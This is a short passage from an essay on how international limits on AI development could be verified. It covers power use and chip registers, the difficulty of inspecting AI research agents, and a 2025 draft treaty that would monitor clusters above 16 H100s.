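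Much of the research behind those improvements uses runs like the one in the last row, which draws about as much power as a supermarket. Chen and colleagues' alignment agents needed only one chip for each training run. Capability research can look the same from outside, and its result may be a few pages of text that a researcher can memorise.

AI agents that do research are even harder to monitor. They run on the same chips as agents that work for customers, so an inspector could not use power bills or a chip register to tell them apart. The inspector would have to read the records of what the agents were doing, which are the records a developer most wants to protect. The mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei eventually hopes for would therefore be among the hardest limits to verify.

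A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need big clusters to test which ideas are worth using. Limits on large clusters would therefore slow software progress too, though nobody knows by how much. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in 2025 goes much further and would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips fit in two ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to cover universities, hospitals and small companies as well as the frontier developers.
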